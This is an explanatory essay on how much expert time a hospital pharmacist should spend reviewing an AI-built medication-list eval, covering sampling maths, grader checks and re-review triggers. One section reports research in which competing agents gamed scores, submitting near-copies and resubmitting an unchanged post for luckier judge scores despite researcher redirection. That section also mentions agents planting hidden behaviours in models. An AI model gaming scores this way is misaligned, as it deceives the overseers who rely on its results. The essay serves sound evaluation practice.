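Before showing any cases, the screen asks the reviewer which medicines staff need on the list and which mistake would do the most harm. She writes that staff need only the medicines the patient should take from now on, and that the worst mistake would be recording a weekly drug as daily. The screen then shows the agent's statement of purpose, which is to list all the medicines mentioned, and she corrects it. The agent changes the instruction and the reference answers that depend on it, adds a check on how often each drug is taken, and reruns the assistant.

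The screen next shows a consultation as plain dialogue. The doctor in it says "hold the ramipril for now", and the screen asks the reviewer to type the medication list she would write. She realises that the hospital has no rule for paused drugs, so she presses Defer and adds a note to ask a colleague. The agent sets aside the other cases in which a doctor pauses a drug. In the next consultation, the patient reports taking "the little white one at night". The screen shows the reference answer, amlodipine 5 mg, only after she answers that nobody could identify the tablet. The agent rewrites the dialogue so that the patient names the drug, and returns the case to her queue.

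After the remaining transcripts, the screen shows the assistant's lists, and the reviewer answers one question about each. For a patient taking metformin, the question is whether every dose is right. The list gives 1000 mg twice daily, and the reviewer passes it.

The screen shows the grader's verdict beside the trace. The grader failed the list for saying "1000 mg" instead of "1 g". The reviewer chooses "The grader is wrong" and types "1000 mg is the same as 1 g".

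The agent proposes a new rule, "accept equivalent doses", and the screen shows three verdicts that would change from Fail to Pass.

| The assistant's list | Reference answer | Her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin 1000 mg twice daily | Metformin 1 g twice daily | Pass: the same dose in another unit |
| Ramipril 5 mg twice daily | Ramipril 10 mg once daily | Fail: the same daily total, but a different instruction |
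| Levothyroxine 0.05 mg once daily | Levothyroxine 50 micrograms once daily | Fail: the hospital wants micrograms here |

She would probably have approved the rule if she had seen only its wording. The agent narrows the rule. The grader now converts between grams and milligrams, but it still compares each single dose and its frequency, and still requires micrograms where the hospital uses them. The screen shows the verdicts again, and this time only the metformin verdict changes.

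When she has finished the cases, the screen reveals the planted errors. She found three of the four but missed a reference answer that left out the aspirin a patient had mentioned in passing. Four errors are too few to estimate how many remain, but the miss suggests that omissions are hard for her to spot. The agent restores the altered cases, then shows her the longest transcripts again and asks only, "Is anything missing from this list?"

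The last screen lists what the reviewer changed, the cases she deferred and the colleague who has to settle them. She signs off on this version of the eval under her own login. If the agent later edits a grader, her signature no longer covers the affected cases, and they return to her queue.

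## How much expert time is enough, and where to spend it

The pharmacist read all 40 cases in one session. If the agent later writes 400, she will probably read only a sample, and the hospital will have to decide how large that sample should be and what else she should do with her time.

### How many cases to read

Suppose a share d of the cases is defective and the pharmacist reads a random n of them. The chance that every case she reads is sound is (1 − d)ⁿ, so:

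chance of meeting at least one defect = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If 5% of the cases are defective, she has to read 59 to have a 95% chance of meeting one. She may still fail to notice it. If she notices a share s of the defects she meets (her sensitivity), the formula becomes:

chance of noticing at least one defect = 1 − (1 − d × s)ⁿ

With a sensitivity of 0.5, the same 59 cases give her only a 78% chance. The table shows how many she would need for 95%.

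| Share of cases with a defect | Cases to read if she notices every defect | Cases to read if she notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

Vets use the same formula to show that a country's cattle are free from an infection. As Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in a review of such methods, nobody can test every animal with a perfect test. Vets therefore choose a low infection rate and test enough animals to detect the infection if it is at least that common. The hospital doesn't know its defect rate either, so it has to choose the lowest rate it wants to be able to detect.

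The formula assumes that the eval is much larger than the sample. If two of forty cases are defective and the pharmacist reads twenty, she has a 76% chance of seeing at least one of the two, whereas the formula gives 64%. If she reads all forty, she will see both, but with a sensitivity of 0.5 she has only a 25% chance of noticing both defects.

Reviewing a sample can show that an eval needs repair, but fixing only the defects in the sample leaves most of the others in place. If 20 of 400 cases are defective, a sample of 59 will contain about three of them. The agent then has to search the other 341 cases for similar faults.

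### When she finds nothing

Even if experts find no defects in a sample, the unreviewed items may have some. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons reporting a series of operations without a death. If an event has not occurred in n patients, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than 3/n. The rule works for n above 30. It comes from solving (1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05 for d, the rate at which seeing no events in n patients would be only 5% likely.

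If the pharmacist finds no defects in 100 cases, up to about 3% of the eval could still be defective, assuming she notices every defect she sees. If she notices only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6%. If she approves cases without checking them, her review provides no evidence about the defect rate. The hospital can roughly estimate the share she notices by planting errors and counting how many she catches.

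Similar cases also make a sample less informative. Animals from one herd tend to resemble each other, and so will consultations that an agent writes from one template. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of cases she reads from each template, and ρ measures how alike cases from the same template are, from 0 (no more alike than any other cases) to 1 (identical). If she reads five cases from each of 20 templates and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3. She then learns about as much from her 100 cases as she would from 33 unrelated ones, and the rule of three gives a limit of 9%. She would learn more by reading one case from each of 100 templates, if the agent used that many.

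### Faults that no sample will show

Reading a sample of the agent's cases won't show the pharmacist which kinds of case are missing. If the agent wrote no consultations about children, whose doses often depend on their weight, she could read all 400 cases and find nothing wrong with any of them. She can look for such gaps by listing the kinds of consultation that come up on her wards in an ordinary week, then comparing her list with the agent's. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI measurement, advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they leave out.

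Sampling is no better at revealing a wrong purpose. A wrong purpose affects every case in the same way, so each new case is not the fresh chance to notice a defect that the formula assumes. The pharmacist may see the mistake in a single case if she has already worked out that staff need only current medicines, but if she has accepted the agent's statement of purpose, the fifty-ninth case is no more likely to reveal it than the first.

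### How many outputs to mark

The pharmacist also has to mark some of the assistant's lists to check the grader. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) works out how many outputs an expert should mark when an LLM judge grades all of them. The method uses the expert's marks on a random subset to correct the judge's grades, with the same aim as correcting a pass rate for the grader's errors.

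The answer depends on R², the share of the variation in the expert's marks that the judge's grades predict. Suppose a team wants a score as precise as 200 expert marks would give, and the judge has graded N outputs. Kim's formula can be rearranged as:

expert marks needed = N × (1 − R²) ÷ (N/200 − R²)

When the judge grades 2,000 outputs, the expert has to mark 65 if the R² is 0.7 and 182 if it is 0.1, so a poor judge saves her almost no work. At an R² of 0.7, she has to mark at least 60 outputs, however many the judge grades.

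The expert should mark more outputs where the judge predicts her marks badly, but this often reduces the total only slightly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge predicts the expert's marks well on half of 1,000 outputs (an R² of 0.8) and poorly on the other half (0.3). The plan that requires the least marking has her mark 33 outputs from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Marking the same share of each half would take about 101.

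The random selection matters more than the quality of the judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method with simulated judges that were biased, made similar errors, or all failed on the same 8% of items. The estimates remained valid in every test because they are based on random human audits. The pharmacist can still favour some lists, provided the software sets and records each list's chance of selection, but she should not estimate the score only from lists she happened to notice. Both methods assume the expert's marks are correct, so neither can fix her misreadings.

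### What should raise or lower the expert's involvement

These formulas give a sample size for a chosen level of precision, but how much precision is worthwhile depends first on the stakes. Meletis and colleagues describe the expected cost of error, which is the chance of missing an infection multiplied by the harm it would do. The best testing programme minimises the sum of that cost and the cost of testing.

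Expert time can be expensive. *Metric Match* (2026), a study of which outputs to have experts label, cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. If an extra hour at that rate makes a wrong decision five percentage points less likely, it is worth buying when the wrong decision would cost more than $10,000 ($500 ÷ 0.05). A harmful dose in a patient's record could easily cost more than that, while a dull podcast summary would not. Kim similarly accepts that a simple agreement check may be enough to rely on a judge for low-stakes benchmarks, but not for monitoring clinical quality.

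Experts can do less where a reliable automatic measure exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods significantly reduced these failures. Public benchmarks for such failures already existed, so this is evidence about problems that people already knew how to measure.

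At the other extreme, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. More hours from the same expert may help little on these tasks, because she would repeat the same mistake. A second expert working separately, or evidence of what happened to patients, would probably help more. The hospital should also not drop a requirement just because code can't check it. NAAIMES warns that automating the grading can push an eval towards whatever is easy to score automatically.

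An eval needs more expert time when its subject is unfamiliar or when the agent that builds it is closely related to the model under test. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found evidence for both. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each build a test of translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, languages with relatively little training text. Each model wrote texts, all three translated them, and the model that wrote them scored the translations.

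Each model ranked first on its own test. Claude, for example, ranked last on the other two. Scoring with an independent metric reduced this advantage but didn't eliminate it, because the models also wrote texts that suited their own habits. The effect was strongest in the languages with the least training text, where models reused a narrow set of phrases. About 22% of Gemini's texts were badly repetitive. More varied texts reduced the bias without removing it.

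These models date from 2025, and current ones may know Bemba better. But every model has subjects it knows less well, so by analogy the pharmacist should look most closely at cases that depend on local abbreviations or rare treatments. If the hospital is comparing two assistants, it should avoid building the eval with a model from either one's family, because that could distort the ranking. Even if it is testing only one, a related builder could make the score too high. If the pharmacist wrote a few cases herself, the hospital could compare them with the agent's.

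An eval that the hospital will use often also warrants more expert time, because a defect distorts every score it gives. The risk is greater if an agent uses the score to improve the assistant, because any wrong answer the grader accepts becomes a way to raise the score.

### What agents did with a score to raise

Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (August 2026) shows how agents behave in that position. It describes three runs in which four to six Claude agents competed at a research task, typically for about 16 hours. The agents submitted a couple of hundred findings per run. A hidden evaluation scored each submission, and a leaderboard ranked them.

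| Task | Metric | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Teach a model bundles of linked concepts, such as red, dog and triangle | Accuracy on hidden data, as long as the model stayed coherent | Improved steadily, though one agent submitted near-copies to profit from random variation in the score |
| Plant a hidden behaviour in a model that survives further training | How well the behaviour and the model's abilities survived a fixed round of training | Reached the top of the scale at once, then built harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked |
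| Collect evidence for a blog post defending a given position | Scores from LLM judges | Resubmitted the same post in the hope of a luckier score |

The choice of metric seems to have mattered a lot. In the most successful run, the agents had no score left to raise, which Arcadia Impact thinks freed them to pursue what the researchers wanted. A rerun went similarly. In the blog run, by contrast, the judges gave the same text 5.75 once and 3.0 another time, so the agents could easily gain points by resubmitting it. The post had barely changed after about 150 submissions.

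The kind of task may have contributed to the outcome. The blog post had no clear standard of success, and the agents had to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance, which Arcadia Impact concedes may have encouraged them to cheat. The three runs differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell how much of the outcome was due to the task and how much to the metric.

Human input during the blog run changed little. The researchers asked the agents to try new ideas, altered the scoring weights and supplied a draft one of them had written. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting. Arcadia Impact attributes this to the new input conflicting with the original instruction to maximise the score. This suggests that people's time is better spent defining the task and metric before a run than correcting the agents during it, but nobody has measured this yet. Arcadia Impact plans to study how success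 varies with the time people spend on that definition work.

Review after a run was unreliable too. A researcher who knew the concept task well judged that run a success and missed the near-copies. Another researcher dismissed a rerun of the blog task as worthless, although one agent had collected useful data from a research forum after a restart. The team discovered both mistakes by copying an agent's conversation partway through and asking the copy about its goal. Agents can lie, so the pharmacist should not rely on these questions alone.

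Hidden cases therefore give the hospital limited protection if an agent sees its score on them after every change. The agent should improve the assistant on one set of cases, and the hospital should score the final version once on another set. If the score jumps, the pharmacist can read some of the lists that raised it.

### Four hours of the pharmacist's time

The following illustrative comparison uses invented timings. The pharmacist has four hours for an eval of forty cases and spends them all at one of the three points where existing tools bring in an expert.

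| | Judging outputs first | Approving each step | Reviewing the finished eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How she spends 240 minutes | 30 of the assistant's lists at 5 minutes each; 30 minutes on criteria; 20 more lists at 3 minutes each to test the graders | 55 minutes on an interview and shared rules; 3 cases built with the agent at 25 minutes each; 37 specifications at about 3 minutes each | 20 minutes on the purpose; 40 cases at 4 minutes each; 20 lists at 3 minutes each to test the grader |
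| The eval asks for every medicine mentioned | Probably catches it when she marks stopped drugs as wrong | Catches it if the interview asks what staff need | Catches it if she states the purpose first, but the agent has to rebuild the cases |
| The assistant records planned doses as current | Probably catches it | Misses it unless she thinks of it or it appears in the 3 cases | Catches it only if the cases include planned doses |
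| Nothing identifies "the little white one" | Misses it, because the agent writes the cases later | Probably misses it, because the specification names amlodipine | Catches it when she writes her own list |
| The grader rejects "1000 mg" | Catches it if one of the 20 lists contains it | Catches it only if it comes up in the 3 cases | Catches it if one of the 20 lists contains it |
| No case involves a child | May notice if real consultations with children are in her sample | Catches it if the agent asks which patients matter | Misses it unless she makes her own list of consultation types |

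An expert who judges outputs first learns the most about the assistant. A failure that affects one list in 20 has a 79% chance of appearing among the first 30 she judges, but a failure that affects one in 200 has only a 14% chance. But she never opens the forty cases, so if four of them are defective, all four stay in the eval.

Step-by-step approval gives her the most influence over what the agent builds, but she sees only three finished cases. If the agent turns a sound specification into a faulty case, she probably won't find out. She may also lose focus while reviewing thirty-seven specifications in a row.

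Reviewing the finished eval is the best way to find the four defective cases, but the least effective way to find failures that the agent didn't test for.

More complicated cases would change the comparison. If each took an hour to inspect, the pharmacist would get through only four of the forty.

### When to review again

Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each task a version, such as 3-D, to record changes. The number goes up when a change, such as new data, a different prompt or different scoring, could make a model's scores incomparable between versions. The letter changes when people have to run the task differently, for instance because a setting was renamed. The hospital could send the eval back to the pharmacist whenever the number goes up.

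Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that without version numbers, people may credit a model with an improvement that came from a change in the eval. For example, if the grader starts accepting "1000 mg", the hospital's score might rise from 92% to 95% even though the assistant is no better.

A change in the eval's version number can't be the only trigger for review, because some reasons for review, such as a new model behind the assistant, don't change the eval.

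| What has changed | What the pharmacist reviews |
|---|---|
| The assistant's model or prompt | New outputs, for new kinds of failure, and a random sample of the grader's verdicts |
| The grader's code, instructions or model | Verdicts that changed on stored outputs, including those she has already marked |
| Some cases or reference answers | The new and edited cases |
| A hospital rule, or the decision that uses the score | The purpose, the criteria and every reference answer they affect |
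| The name of a setting | Nothing |

New cases need their own sample. If the pharmacist found no defects in 100 of the original 400 cases, that is not evidence about the 200 cases the agent adds later, especially if a different model writes them.

She may also need to mark more lists, even if nothing has changed, when the hospital must choose between two systems with similar results. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends collecting more trusted labels if the margins of error are too wide to tell two systems apart. The extra marking is worthwhile only if the hospital would act on the difference.

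NAAIMES recommends periodic human review alongside automated scoring. The hospital should set a date for the next review, because the supplier may update the assistant's model without announcing it, and staff may start using the lists for something the pharmacist never considered.
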